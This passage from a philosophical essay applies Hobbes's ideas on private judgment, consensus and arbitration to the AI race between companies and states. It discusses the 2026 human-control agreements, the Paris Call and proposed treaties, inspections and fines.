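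Some creeds may not allow a peaceful reading. Lloyd says nobody can know in advance whether the Qur'an supports political obedience in the way Hobbes thought the Bible did. Hobbes believed that all truths are consistent, so a true religion could never conflict with the laws of nature that require peace. But this doesn't help settle a conflict with someone who is sure that a false creed is true.

Another doubt concerns Hobbes's appeal to self-interest. In *Religious conflict and moral consensus*, Eggers (2018) thinks Hobbes hoped that readers of every faith could agree on the value of survival and derive morality from it. But people in political disputes usually share some moral ideas already. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in all the major religions, and believers who regard it as holy may dislike hearing that it is merely prudent. Eggers also cites experiments by the psychologist Jonathan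 Haidt in which people kept moral convictions they could not defend. He tentatively concludes that Hobbes would have done better to start from shared moral ideas.

This is a strong objection to the argument from safety but a weaker one to redescription, which starts from what believers hold sacred. It also suggests that it is a mistake to appeal only to AI developers' commercial interests. A safety campaigner who hears only that caution is good for the share price may wonder whether the speaker has understood her.

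The philosopher John Rawls proposed a more liberal kind of agreement that he called an overlapping consensus. Citizens with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. Rawls assumes that these citizens already want to cooperate on fair terms, whereas Hobbes also wanted to persuade people who might not. The United States and China have no common government that could teach them a single doctrine, so an overlapping consensus is probably the most they could reach.

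### An arbiter whose ruling replaces private judgment

Venezia's view that an order replaces a person's own weighing of reasons suggests another way to settle such a conflict. Hobbes contrasts orders with counsel, which the listener weighs along with her other reasons. Someone who accepts the law's authority pays her taxes even when her interests on balance favour keeping the money. Unlike Lloyd, who thinks people must see that obedience serves what they care about, Venezia thinks they can obey a ruling that does not.

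An arbitration panel could help developers who disagree about risk, such as Ada, who wanted to build, and Ben, who thought it was too dangerous. If both accept the panel's ruling, neither has to convince the other. But they must first agree on the panel, and Ada may refuse if she expects it to share Ben's fears. Someone who thinks the panel could order her to betray her cause has even more reason to refuse.

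Most outside evaluators of AI now give counsel in this sense. They test a model and report what they find, and the company decides what to do. An evaluator would have authority only if the company had agreed to follow its decisions even when the company's own experts disagreed.

### What AI developers might accept

An AI company's founding documents are its nearest equivalent to Scripture. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. An employee who joined because of that promise might listen to an argument based on it, even if she would ignore the same argument from a regulator. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, so the promise still depends on private judgment.

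Some convictions can be reinterpreted in ways that allow compromise. Andreessen bases his case for speed on the lives that AI could save. A critic could accept the duty to save lives and argue that it requires delaying only systems that might kill everyone, while medical AI goes ahead. Sutton wants any succession by AI to be voluntary, and nobody can consent to a change that an uncontrolled machine forces on them. He therefore has a reason to support human control for now, though he would resist a central authority that enforced it. Thiel's followers fear a world government that watches every keystroke, but might tolerate a treaty under which states only count the chips in large data centres.

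Effective accelerationists would be harder to persuade. Beff Jezos and bayeslord value variety because they think progress depends on it, so a critic could warn them that a race might end with one all-powerful AI and no variety. The warning might turn them against a monopoly, but it would give them little reason to slow down.

On Lloyd's reading, Hobbes also makes the moral argument, without relying on a sacred text, that people act against reason when they do what they condemn in others. In a review of *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes*, Matthew Noah Smith gives the example of a ruler who wants to invade his neighbour to spread what he believes is the one true religion. He would never accept her invading him to spread hers, so he has no good reason to invade. The same goes for a government that claims the right to dominate the world through AI because its own values are best.

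Smith then imagines a lover of chaos, who wants to fight and is happy for everyone else to fight too. An accelerationist who wants every company, including his rivals, to race is just as consistent, and the argument gives him no reason to stop. Smith sketches, but does not endorse, the reply that anyone who acts must want some power, which chaos would destroy.

### "Human control" in 2026

Leaders with very different convictions have begun to use the phrase "human control". *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that President Xi used it at the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs on AI. After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

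Both sides can support the agreement for their own reasons. A Chinese official may take it to mean that the Communist Party will stay in charge, and an American general may take it to mean that commanders will. Safety advocates can welcome it as a small protection against losing control to machines, and most accelerationists could accept it because it does not slow research. Nobody had to reinterpret a belief to reach the agreement, so it is closer to an overlapping consensus than to redescription.

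The agreement is easy to accept partly because it leaves much open. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying the agreement has "nothing to do with competition", so both countries can keep racing. It covers only "major" military actions. Human involvement could mean approving each strike or writing the machine's rules months earlier. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work, and they have not named anyone to judge complaints.

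The Paris Call, which France launched on 9 November, is also about civilian AI. Its signatories want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", according to the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Safety advocates can sign because they want AI to be safe and secure, and accelerationists because they want it to be useful and widely available. The phrase does not specify what should happen when a useful model would be dangerous if widely available.

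Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed Macron's Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised ways to shut systems down and outside testing "where appropriate", which they will apparently decide for themselves. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak.

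British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to include the United States and China in a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree that humans must always control AI, and proposes four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong.
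- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

China could probably endorse all four guardrails. It could not easily endorse Burnham's remark that "elected governments" must shape AI's future, but he left that out of the guardrails. Successionists might object to the word "always", which would rule out even a peaceful and voluntary transfer of power.

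A country could sign an agreement sincerely and still not know how to comply. Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A cautious government might conclude that it must not build such systems, while a bolder one might decide to build them and improve the methods.

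Burnham's plan comes closest to providing an arbiter, because outside experts would check the developers. He has not said who would appoint them or what would happen after a bad report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, says Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Other countries may doubt its neutrality because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

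### Whether the remedy extends to states

Hobbes proposed a sovereign to end private judgment within a country. In her own chapter of *Hobbes Today*, Lloyd argues against extending this solution to countries through a world government. She thinks Hobbes underestimated how badly war between states could hurt civilians, but she expects a world government to cause rebellions. Differences of language and religion would create factions, and rebels far from the capital would have more hope of success. Above all, people might die to resist norms that outsiders imposed on them, even liberal norms of toleration.

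She allows one exception in a footnote, which is that people might unite voluntarily against an extraterrestrial attack until they defeated it. A hostile superintelligence could be a similar threat, but people would have to agree that the threat existed, and AI experts disagree even about how likely it is.

Lloyd recommends treaties and arbitration for ordinary conflicts. Under one of Hobbes's laws of nature, people should give up rights that they want others to give up, provided the others do so too. So if the United States wants China to limit AI training, it must accept the same limits. Lloyd thinks groups of countries could punish violators without a world sovereign.

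Two features of her account would cause trouble in an AI race. First, a treaty binds a country only until it has a new reason to doubt that its partner will comply, and a credible rumour about a hidden data centre could be enough. Second, each country judges for itself whether its survival is in danger, so a government that thought a rival's superintelligence would destroy it could attack and call this self-defence.

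Lloyd attributes transcendent interests to people rather than to states, but governments have to allow for what their people will resist. A Chinese or American leader might want a treaty for purely practical reasons but be unable to keep it if enough soldiers or voters regarded it as surrender. Each government would then have to redescribe the treaty at home. Chinese officials could present it as a matter of national independence, and American officials could present it as a defence of democracy.

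### Changing the payoffs instead

Inspections, penalties and shared gains do not require anyone to change a conviction. Inspections help most with people who race because they expect others to. In the earlier example where haste reduced each developer's payoff by 3, a developer did better to race if it thought the probability that its rival was racing was above one third. If its estimate starts at 50 percent, and inspectors who would catch a racing rival 80 percent of the time find nothing, the estimate falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent, and the developer does better to be cautious. If the inspectors would catch a racing rival only half the time, the estimate would fall to exactly one third, the threshold.

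Even people with the best motives may need assurance that others will join in. Aaron James, in another chapter of *Hobbes Today*, imagines someone deciding whether to spend all her spare money on cutting carbon emissions. If others do not do the same, she achieves almost nothing with money that could have helped the poor. A safety-minded company that pauses alone may likewise give up its influence over AI without making anyone safer. Inspections could therefore reassure safety advocates who build AI and officials who fear an attack. They would do little to restrain someone who wants to be first for its own sake.

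Fines work best on people who care about money. In the version where haste costs 1, a developer who values first place at 10 gains at most 2 by racing, so with a one-in-two chance of being caught, any fine above 4 is enough to deter it. If the developer values first place at 1,000, the fine must be above 499. That is about fifty times what first place is worth to an ordinary competitor, and probably more than a court could collect.

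A share of the profits would appeal to people in the AI industry who are motivated by money. A material offer may also satisfy some people with national convictions. For example, a Chinese leader who mainly wants independence might accept a guaranteed supply of chips. An American who thinks his country is destined to lead would probably not accept second place in return for any material offer, although a symbolic concession might do more for him than money.

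Developers who rank their cause above everything else might ignore every penalty, but they still need chips and electricity. If inspectors could find a forbidden project and governments could cut off its power, the developers would have little hope of success. The governments would still need engineers and police officers to carry out the shutoff, so they would have to persuade at least those people that it was right.
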